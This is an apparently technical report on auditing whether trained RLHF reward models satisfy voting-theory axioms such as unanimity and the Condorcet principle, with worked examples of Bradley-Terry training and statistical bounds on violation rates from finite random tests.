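# Testing whether a trained reward model satisfies a voting axiom from finite samples

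## Reward models, voting rules and the axioms at issue

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to each response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to human judgement, people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Because people disagree but each response gets only one score, training the reward model combines conflicting preferences into a single ranking.

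Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has examined how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice since the eighteenth century. One of its main tools is the axiom, a condition that a voting rule must meet on every set of ballots to which the condition applies. In the past few years, researchers have begun to judge reward-model training by the same axioms, but most of their results are theorems about idealised versions of training. Finding out whether an actual training procedure satisfies an axiom usually requires testing it, and a test covers only a finite number of cases.

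### Training on comparisons

Each item in the training data has three parts: a prompt, the response that an annotator preferred, and the response that the annotator rejected. Write r(y) for the score of response y to some fixed prompt. Training rests on a model of choice that bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

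P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising a loss, the sum over all comparisons of

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

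A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Theorists often add a small penalty on large scores, which fixes the constant and keeps the scores finite when one response wins every comparison.

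Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer y to y′ and 30% prefer y′. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that y is preferred is also 70%, which requires y to score about 0.85 higher than y′. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, the 30% reflect noise in judgments of a quality that everyone perceives. But if those annotators have good reasons for their different view, the 0.85 difference is a compromise between two groups, set by the loss function and perhaps never considered by anyone.

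### Training as an election

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe reward model training in terms of voting theory. The annotators are voters, the things they compare are alternatives, and the training algorithm is the voting rule, or aggregation rule, except that it returns a reward function rather than a winner. An alternative could be a response to one prompt, a prompt and response together, or the language model that wrote the response. This report uses the first definition, which is the usual choice.

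A profile is the full list of the voters' preferences. In textbook voting theory, every voter ranks every alternative, but in a preference dataset each annotator compares only a few pairs, and most pairs go uncompared. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) therefore uses a partial profile, which is a finite list of comparisons from each voter. The rule takes all the lists and returns the reward function with the smallest total loss. The loss has no term for who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as one kind of "hidden context", which affects the data but is not given to the reward model.

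In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI system compares responses using written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such principles, rather than people, could be the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy adopt this reading, partly because three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) will agree on a comparison far more often than a large crowd of annotators.

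On either reading, the training procedure is the aggregation rule, and a trained reward model is the outcome of one election. Some axioms compare the outcomes of two elections, so testing them requires a second round of training.

### The axioms

A small election can illustrate most of the definitions. Five annotators rank three answers to a question. A is brief, B is detailed, and C repeats B in clumsier words. Three annotators like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two like detail and rank them B, C, A. The Borda rule gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it on each ballot. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins.

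*Anonymity* means that the result does not depend on who cast which ballot. If a voter who prefers brevity and a voter who prefers detail swap ballots, there are still three ballots of one kind and two of the other, so the result must stay the same. Conitzer and colleagues are not sure that anonymity belongs in AI development at all, since a developer might have good reason to give experienced annotators more weight. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all alternatives alike. If A and B swap places on every ballot, they must swap places in the result, so A becomes the Borda winner. A rule that broke ties alphabetically would violate neutrality.

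*Unanimity*, also known as Pareto optimality, requires the result to rank one alternative above another whenever every voter does. All five annotators put B above C, so to satisfy the axiom, a reward model trained on their rankings must score B higher than C.

Some more demanding conditions are based on majority votes between pairs of alternatives. An alternative that beats each of the others head to head is a Condorcet winner, and the *Condorcet principle* requires the rule to elect it. In the example, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda rule elects B and therefore fails the principle. *Pairwise majority consistency* extends the idea to the whole ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such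 a ranking exists and a reward function of the permitted kind can produce it. In the example, B beats C by five votes to nil, so this ranking is A, B, C.

A ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority may not exist. If three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pairwise majority consistency requires nothing. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes the Condorcet principle as the weaker of the two conditions. But its first lemma shows that a cycle among the losing alternatives means pairwise majority consistency requires nothing for that profile, even when a Condorcet winner beats them all. A rule can therefore satisfy pairwise majority consistency and still fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

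*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how the voters order those two. Suppose the two voters who prefer detail now rank the answers B, A, C. No voter has changed their order of A and B, but the Borda scores are now 8 for A and 7 for B. The winner has changed to A, so the Borda rule violates the axiom.

Arrow's theorem (1951) concerns rules that turn every possible profile of rankings of three or more alternatives into one collective ranking. Any such rule that satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives is a dictatorship, meaning that the collective ranking always follows one particular voter's strict preferences.

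According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem is that independence of irrelevant alternatives must be given up. A reward model cannot avoid this by giving up a consistent ordering instead, because its scores always put the responses in one. Auditing for this axiom on unrestricted rankings therefore has little point, because the theorem already guarantees a violation somewhere if the training procedure respects unanimity and no single annotator dictates the result.

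*Monotonicity* requires that a winning alternative still win if it moves up on one voter's ballot and everything else stays the same. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, calls this form non-negative responsiveness. The Borda rule satisfies it because the move adds points only to the winner. In a two-round election, however, extra support can make the winner lose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates. Suppose that of seventeen voters, six rank A, B, C, five rank C, A, B, four rank B, C, A, and two rank B, A, C. A and B lead the first round with six votes each, C drops out, and A wins the second round by eleven to six. If the last two voters move A to first place, B has only four votes and drops out instead of C, and C then beats A by nine to eight.

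Tideman recalls that *independence of clones* began with a school election. When he was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters had all ranked Michelle second, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot. Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more alternatives, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether some member of the set wins, though it may change which clone wins. In the five-annotator election, B and C are clones, and the Borda rule elects A when C is removed.

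### What the Bradley-Terry loss computes

The Borda rule has appeared in nearly every example because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does. The conditions are that each response can take any score, that the data cover every pair equally often, and that there are enough comparisons for the recorded shares to match the true ones. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

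The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score r(y) must leave the loss flat. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every alternative y,

sum over the others z of predicted P(y ≻ z) = sum over the others z of the observed share that prefers y to z

Dividing both sides by the number of other alternatives makes the right-hand side y's average win rate, which is the mean share of comparisons that it wins against each of the others. The fit reproduces every average win rate exactly, but not necessarily the result of any single pairing. Since a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every opponent, the alternative with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. Average win rates are Borda points on another scale, because each ballot gives an alternative one point for every opponent ranked below it. Procaccia and colleagues show that,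 with the penalty on large scores, the observed average win rate equals the predicted one plus a small multiple of the score, and the order stays the same.

For the five annotators the calculation comes out as follows, with A's score set to zero.

| Alternative | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average win rate | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (B), 60% (C) | 0.60 | 6 | 0 |
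| B | 40% (A), 100% (C) | 0.70 | 7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% (A), 0% (B) | 0.20 | 2 | −1.24 |

The fitted scores imply that 42% of annotators prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, but the true figure is 60% in both cases. The equation constrains only A's average, in which these two errors cancel. RLHF can therefore pass over a Condorcet winner, a risk that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces to the same Borda connection. The next stage of training can magnify B's lead of 0.31. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the language model's probability for a response grows by a factor of e^(βr), where β is the strength of optimisation. With β at 10, B's probability relative to A's rises roughly twentyfold.

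The result depends on how developers prepare the data. Many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of majority contests they win. With the same five annotators, A would then come first. An audit therefore has to treat this step as part of the aggregation rule, even though it looks like data cleaning.

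The condition that any score is available also matters. The Borda rule satisfies unanimity, so idealised training does too. In a real reward model, all the scores come from one set of weights, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which each response is a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They proved that for a broad family of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry, there are profiles in which every voter prefers one response to another but the less preferred response gets the higher reward.

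Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with a single voter who strongly prefers a to both b and c, and slightly prefers c to b. If the weights have a fixed total size, the loss is lowest when nearly all of that size goes into separating a from the rest, and c ends up below b, contrary to the only voter's preference. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights in much the same way, even when nobody imposes a limit. They find the same failure for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, so a more flexible model does not automatically help. These are worst-case constructions, which establish that a bad profile exists but not how often similar profiles occur in practice.

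### Which axioms suit reward learning

Conitzer and colleagues want these axioms brought into AI development because they think RLHF already aggregates preferences, but opaquely. They argue that choosing the rule deliberately should make the result fairer and more widely accepted. Ge and colleagues add a reason for using axioms in particular. Accuracy would be the natural standard if annotators were all estimating one true quality, but when they differ over values there may be no truth to estimate. The procedure must then be judged by whether it treats their opinions sensibly.

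None of these researchers wants to adopt every voting axiom. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the axioms that fit the application. They single out independence of clones, noting that two chatbot responses, unlike two restaurants, may often be nearly identical.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks all of them. A reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen, on behalf of people who may never have been asked. A usable axiom must therefore apply to scores and specify whether it covers only the responses and voters in the training data or all possible ones. By this standard, they find no clear translation for the majority axiom (an alternative that most voters rank first should win) or resolvability (the rule should not produce ties),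 because the goal is no longer to choose one winner. They also consider strategyproofness (voters cannot gain by voting insincerely) less pressing when there are so many alternatives.

Not everyone agrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the incentive to misreport among the main dangers of their Borda result. Nasipuri and colleagues easily translate the majority axiom by requiring that the response most voters rank first get the highest score. The better question about the majority axiom is whether that condition is worth requiring.

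Dai and Fleisig preserve unanimity. If everyone in the population values one response above another by more than some margin, its score must be higher by more than that margin, whether or not the response appeared in training. Their version of the Condorcet principle is less faithful. It replaces the majority vote with the average difference in how much voters value the two responses, so two voters with strong feelings can outweigh three with mild ones. This may be a sensible requirement, but a procedure could pass a test of it and still fail the Condorcet principle as voting theorists understand it, so anyone reporting a test result has to say which version they tested.

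Even if the axiom has one exact meaning, it is a statement about every profile. With five voters and three alternatives there are 7,776 profiles of strict rankings, and a computer could check a simple rule like Borda's on all of them. With a hundred voters and ten alternatives there are about 10^656. In reward learning the alternatives are texts, with no practical limit on their number, and each new profile may require training a network again. An audit can cover only finitely many cases, usually rather few, which leaves open what those cases can establish about the rest.

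## Which axioms can be checked on one trained model

A single election can reveal a violation of unanimity. If all five annotators prefer B to C and the trained reward model scores C higher, training has violated the axiom. Monotonicity concerns what happens to a winner when one voter moves it up, so a violation always involves two elections, before and after the move. An auditor with one trained reward model knows the result of only one.

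### One profile or two

In *The Theory of Social Choice*, Fishburn (1973) called an axiom intraprofile if it applies to one profile at a time and interprofile if it relates the results on several. Unanimity is intraprofile. Monotonicity, neutrality, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are interprofile, and each relates the results on two profiles.

Fishburn explained his classes mainly by example. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) make them exact with a number they call an axiom's dimensionality. It is the smallest k such that, whenever a rule violates the axiom, the rule's results on some k profiles prove the violation. Unanimity and the Condorcet principle have dimensionality 1. Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (a strict form of monotonicity in which extra support must also break ties) have dimensionality 2. The highest value they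 know of among axioms of this general kind is 3, for reinforcement, which says that if two separate electorates choose overlapping sets of winners, the combined electorate must choose exactly the overlap.

A fixed-model test, which only scores inputs with one already trained model, cannot by itself prove a violation of monotonicity, anonymity or independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whatever scores the model gives, they could have come from a procedure that ignores the ballots and always returns those scores. Such a procedure satisfies all three axioms, because changing the ballots never changes its output.

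Two-profile axioms can sometimes be tested in combination. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness together. Suppose that a prompt has only two responses and that 60 of 100 annotators prefer the first. If the reward model scores the second one higher, the training procedure must violate at least one of the three axioms, though the scores don't show which. Neutrality seems the most likely, since a reward model's scores depend on the content of the responses and on what it learned from other prompts.

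Nondictatorship requires that no single voter always decide the result. An auditor can prove that it holds by finding, for each voter, one profile where the result differs from that voter's top choice. Proving that it fails is much harder and may require checking every profile, because a rule might follow the first voter's top choice on all profiles but one.

Even an axiom about single profiles can be a claim about one result or about the whole procedure. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, contrast "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" with "The rule must be Pareto-efficient". A rule can meet the first requirement on some profiles and not on others. A developer who says that a reward model respects unanimity may mean that this model's scores agree with its annotators wherever they all agree, or that the training procedure would achieve this with any annotators. A model that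 violates unanimity refutes both claims, but one that satisfies it supports only the first. Abramowitz and Mattei observe that people can often see the profile and the outcome of a decision but not the rule, because knowing the rule means knowing what it would have done with other profiles.

### What each test costs

A retraining test changes the preference data, trains a second reward model and compares it with the first. The table shows which axioms need a retraining test. The letter m stands for the number of responses in a test case.

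| Axiom | What the tester varies | Cost of one more test case |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The pair of responses | Every voter's preference on the pair, and 2 scores |
| Condorcet principle | The set of responses | Majority votes on at least m − 1 pairs, and m scores |
| Pairwise majority consistency | The set of responses | Majority votes on all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and m scores |
| Anonymity | Who cast which ballot | One training run, or none if training ignores annotators' identities |
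| Neutrality | Which response each preference refers to | One training run |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Preferences about other responses | One training run |
| Monotonicity | One voter's support for the winner | One training run |
| Independence of clones | Whether the data include a near-copy | One training run |

Testing an axiom by retraining takes much more computation than checking one on a trained model. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons of two responses each. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so one pass over the data takes about as much as scoring 600,000 responses. With the computation needed for a single retraining test, an auditor could check 300,000 pairs for unanimity, if the voters' preferences on them were known. Retraining also adds noise, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random,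 and two runs on the same data can end with slightly different scores. A tester may therefore need several runs with the original ballots and several with the changed ones to show that the changed ballots caused the changed result.

Unlike the other two-profile axioms, anonymity can be checked by reading the training code. The standard loss has no term for who made a comparison, so if two annotators swap all their ballots, only the order of the training data changes. The code also shows whether the developer gives some annotators extra weight, which breaks the axiom.

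Independence of clones doesn't fit neatly into Fishburn's scheme. His profiles cover every conceivable alternative, and he lets the set of available ones vary separately. He therefore classifies as intraprofile a condition he calls reduction, which requires that removing y not change the result if everyone prefers x to y. In an ordinary election, officials can cross out a name and recount the same ballots. In reward learning, removing a response also removes its comparisons from the training data, so the developer has to train again even though no voter has changed their mind. The amount of training therefore depends on the number of elections, and a test of independence of clones needs two.

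### Finding pairs on which everyone agrees

A unanimity test needs only two scores. The hard part is establishing that all the voters agree about the pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy's unanimity axiom for reward learning requires the reward model to rank a pair the way the voters do if the same comparison appears in every voter's list. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair. If such a dataset has more than one annotator, no comparison appears in every list, so every reward model passes. The population-wide version that Dai and Fleisig propose does constrain reward models trained on such a dataset, but nobody can observe whether the entire population agrees.

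Treating each single label as a unanimous vote would turn the test into an ordinary accuracy test. When the model disagreed with a label, the likely reason would often be that the annotator held a minority view. Even three matching labels are weak evidence of unanimity. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it 51% of the time. Ten will all prefer it only 11% of the time, so ten matching labels are much better evidence, but requiring that many may leave few pairs to test.

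Treating principles as voters is one way around this, because an AI judge can cheaply compare any two responses under every principle, which gives the tester a complete set of votes even for newly written pairs. If the voters are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a violation means that the reward model prefers a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

With this approach, an apparent violation may only mean that the judge misapplied a principle. The approach also assumes that the principles were the voters in the election under audit. If the developer instead trained on annotators' overall preferences, the annotators were the voters, and they may have preferred a response for its humour even though it did worse on all three principles. A reward model that agrees with them has not violated unanimity among its voters.

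Tests of the two majority conditions need more votes. Checking pairwise majority consistency takes six majority votes for four responses and 45 for ten. The tester must then confirm that the majorities form a ranking, not a cycle, and that the reward model could have produced that ranking. Ge and colleagues show that a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can check this second condition when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but there is no equally simple check for deep networks.

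A tester learns less about a network when it fails the Condorcet principle than when it fails unanimity. A model can violate the Condorcet principle even after ideal Bradley-Terry training, because that training follows the Borda rule. The Borda rule never violates unanimity, so a reversed unanimous preference must have some other cause, such as uneven data, unfinished training or a model that cannot give every response its own score.

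### How an optimal fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues were the first to prove, for linear rewards (weighted sums of fixed features), that restricted scores alone can cause this, even with complete data and perfect optimisation. Halpern and colleagues explain how linear rewards correspond to one way of building reward models in practice, which is to replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a single linear layer and train only that layer.

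Their construction starts with three responses that have two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two-thirds of the voters value the sum of the features and rank the responses a, b, c. The other third dislike the first feature, don't care about the second, and rank the responses c, b, a. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of 0.

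We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b are 0.01 lower on the first feature, and the copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value the copy of c at 0.01 and c at 0, so every voter prefers the copy. The new comparisons barely change the fit, which moves to about (0.46, 0.02). The reward model scores the copy of c at −0.004, below c's 0, which reverses a unanimous preference. The model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because it doesn't return the majority ranking, which is the larger group's ranking.

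Ge and colleagues then tried counting only the majority's choice on each pair, as many developers do when they prepare data. With linear rewards, this guarantees pairwise majority consistency. However, they proved that no linear rule that uses only majority results can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule treats a vote of ten to zero the same as a vote of six to four. For the same reason, once a developer has replaced the votes with majority choices, an auditor cannot tell from the data which pairs were unanimous.

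Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. The rule is guaranteed to satisfy the axioms without testing, at least for the responses being ranked, but it requires knowing which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

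### An example with one voter

The mechanism is easier to see in Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter case, illustrated here with numbers chosen to fit their conditions. The voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Responses a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and ranks them a, c, b. The reward model's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

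The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.447, 0.894). They order every pair correctly, but the weights of that length that minimise the loss are about (0.998, 0.055).

| Comparison | Loss with the voter's weights | Loss with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The best weights give b a score of 0 and c a score of −0.09, which reverses the only voter's preference. The reversal adds 0.07 to the loss on one comparison, but the same weights lower the loss on the other two by 0.40 because they separate a more clearly from b and c. c scores above b only if the second weight exceeds the first, and every weight vector of length 1 that meets this condition has a total loss above 1.49.

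If the limit on the weights' length were higher than about 4.3, the best fit would put c above b. At that length, a would be so far ahead that increasing its lead would improve the fit only slightly, and the order of b and c would matter more. A developer might therefore remove this particular violation by loosening a penalty on large weights.

Loosening the penalty does not help in the construction of Ge and colleagues, which has no explicit limit on the weights. Disagreement among voters keeps the weights moderate there, because when a third of the voters rank a pair the other way, a large score difference on that pair raises the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget that goes mainly to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences.

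### More flexible models and more even data

More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy constructed, for every fixed degree, a dataset with three voters on which the best-fitting polynomial reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They also showed that neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units can violate unanimity at every fixed width of two or more, given a suitable bound on the weights. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

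Both proofs use two responses that are almost at the same point, and the voters agree only on how to rank that pair. The positions of the other responses force the best fit to slope in a direction that ranks the pair opposite to the voters.

The proofs fix the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. Larger models require larger datasets. For polynomials, the construction uses 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 responses at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100, with every voter comparing every pair. Smaller counterexamples may exist, since the construction was chosen to simplify the proof, not to minimize the number of responses. But for a fixed set of distinct responses, a large enough model can give each one its own score, and with complete data it then satisfies unanimity, as the Borda rule does. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture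 that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind language models, whenever the architecture is fixed and the weights have suitable bounds.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changes to the data. In the linear model, a comparison is an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They proved that if the arrows have equal lengths and cover all directions evenly, and at least two voters differ, the best linear fit satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that are not in the data.

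With even coverage, the best-fitting weights cannot reverse a preference that all the voters share. When the length of the weights is held fixed, each voter's share of the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that voter's own weights, and it falls as the angle narrows. If the fitted weights reversed a shared preference, turning them in the direction all the voters prefer would narrow the angle for every voter and reduce the total loss.

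Unanimity can still fail with only two voters if the feature differences have evenly spread directions but vary in length. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data. Suppose that 51% of voters care only about the first feature and 49% only about the second. The axiom requires the reward model to follow the first group exactly and ignore the second, but the fitted weights lie between the two. If two voters in a hundred changed sides, the axiom would require the opposite result. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, and a compromise does seem better here. So even a real violation of the axiom may not be a fault in the reward model.

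### What the proofs leave to testing

Training linear rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss is known to reverse unanimous preferences on some datasets, so there is no point in testing whether the procedure always respects unanimity. But a test can still be useful for checking whether a particular model, trained on particular data, has reversed any such preference. The one-voter example shows that this can depend on a detail as small as the limit on the weights.

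The proofs also give little indication of how serious a reversal is likely to be. In each construction, the voters' shared preference is slight compared with their preferences on other pairs. In the six-response example, every voter prefers the copy of c to c by 0.01, while the larger group prefers a to c by 3. With a margin of 0.05, Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity would not count this as a violation. A tester should record the size of the error in the scores and, where the data allow it, how strong the voters' shared preference is, because misordering near-copies is less serious than misordering a good answer and a dangerous one.

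When every voter has judged every pair in the training data, a unanimity test can cover all of those pairs. Scoring each training response once takes less compute than a single pass of training, and the scores determine whether that model satisfies unanimity on that profile. But reward models are mainly used to score responses that no annotator has seen. There are far too many of those to check, so a tester can only take a sample.

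## What a run of random tests establishes

A random sample with no violations puts an upper limit on a reward model's violation rate, which is the probability that a test case drawn from a stated distribution violates the axiom. It does not prove that the model satisfies the axiom on untested cases. The limit depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible cases, so it is the same for a thousand possible cases as for 10^656. It holds only if the draws are independent and the tester can recognise a violation.

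### When every test passes

Suppose the violation rate is ε. One random test passes with probability 1 − ε, and N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. At a rate of 1%, 400 tests would all pass only 1.8% of the time, so an auditor who sees 400 passes has good grounds for rejecting a rate that high. In general, the auditor picks a small risk of error δ, usually 5%, and rules out every rate for which

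(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

Because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), every rate of at least ln(1/δ)/N meets this condition. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so after N clean tests the violation rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

| Clean tests | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
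| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

The 95% means that an auditor who follows the rule will state too low a limit in at most 5% of audits, whatever the true rate is. The probability that this model's rate is below 3/N also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing.

Running 3,000 unanimity tests on a trained model requires 6,000 scores, which is little work if the votes are already available. Three million tests take about as much computation as ten training runs on a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Tests that require retraining the model can rarely be run thousands of times. An auditor who can run only 20 of them and sees no violation still cannot rule out a violation rate of 13%.

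### When some tests fail

A single confirmed failure proves that the axiom does not hold, however many other tests passed. What remains uncertain is how often it fails. If k of N tests fail, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a range for the rate. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Both come from the binomial formula for the probability of exactly j failures, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of N:

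C(N, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(N − j)

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

With no failures, the upper end is 0.12% rather than 0.1%, because the interval allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side, while the 3/N rule puts the whole 5% on one side. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same interval for rates of harmful output. The interval is wide even for fairly large samples, and ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give a range from 0.05% to 0.18%.

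These calculations assume that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance and that nobody used the test cases to improve the model. If a developer corrects the model after a failure and the same 3,000 cases then pass, those passes don't support the 0.1% limit, and the auditor has to draw new cases.

### What weakens the bound

Many axioms apply to only some of the cases a tester draws. Unanimity, for example, applies only to pairs on which all the voters agree. If the axiom applies to a share p of the draws, getting N useful tests takes about N/p draws. If 80% of people prefer the better response in every pair, ten annotators are unanimous on only 11% of pairs, so 3,000 useful tests take about 28,000 draws and 280,000 judgments. A tester who stopped at 3,000 draws would have only about 320 unanimous pairs. If none of them failed, the violation rate among unanimous pairs could still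 be 0.9%.

Independence of clones is an extreme case because random profiles so rarely contain clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that perfect clones are unlikely in any large election, since a few voters always have unusual preferences. In a random ranking of ten alternatives, a given pair is adjacent with probability 2/10, so ten random voters all rank that pair side by side in about one profile in ten million. With 45 pairs, roughly one profile in 217,000 contains two clones, and 3,000 useful tests would take some 650 million profiles. A tester has to construct the clones instead, and the limit then covers only cases constructed that way.

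Tests that share a prompt are not independent. Suppose 3,000 test pairs come from 100 random prompts, 30 pairs each, and the reward model misranks every pair on 2% of all prompts and no pair on the rest. The violation rate is 2%, which 3,000 independent tests would almost certainly reveal, but a sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of the bad ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two tests on the same prompt. With ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. But ρ cannot be estimated from a run without failures, so it is safer to count prompts instead of tests, and 100 prompts without a failure give an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate.

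Testing more prompts is therefore usually more informative than sampling more responses per prompt, and it may also help to vary the wording of each prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a language model's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst of 25 rewordings. Reward models may be less sensitive to wording, but an auditor has no reason to assume so. In a retraining test, each pair of training runs is one independent observation, so scoring 3,000 responses with the same two models still counts as one retraining test.

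If the reward model scores the worse response only 0.001 higher, the order may depend on rounding or on the random starting weights. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, neighbouring values around 5 are 0.03 apart, so smaller differences are lost. The tester should therefore set a margin and count a reversal only if the worse response leads by more than that. The margin should be stated before testing, because one picked after seeing the scores can make almost any result look clean. One way to choose it is to train twice on the same data and see how much the score differences change. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5%, and a lead of 0.5 to 62%. With a margin of 0.1, 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound only on the rate of reversals larger than 0.1, and smaller ones could still be common.

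Finally, testing several axioms raises the chance of error. With eight independent tests, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the stated limits is too low can reach 34%. Dividing the 5% risk by eight keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, even if the tests share cases. The limit for each axiom then rises from 3/N to 5.1/N, or 0.17% after 3,000 clean tests. This is the easiest of these problems to fix because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of axioms.

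### Rules that break an axiom only occasionally

A voting rule can violate an axiom and still pass nearly every random test. Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, simulated 16 million elections with a statistical model that reproduces the mix of ballots in real elections. With a million voters, instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, failed to elect a Condorcet winner in 0.30% of elections. At that rate, a run of 400 random tests would find no violation 30% of the time.

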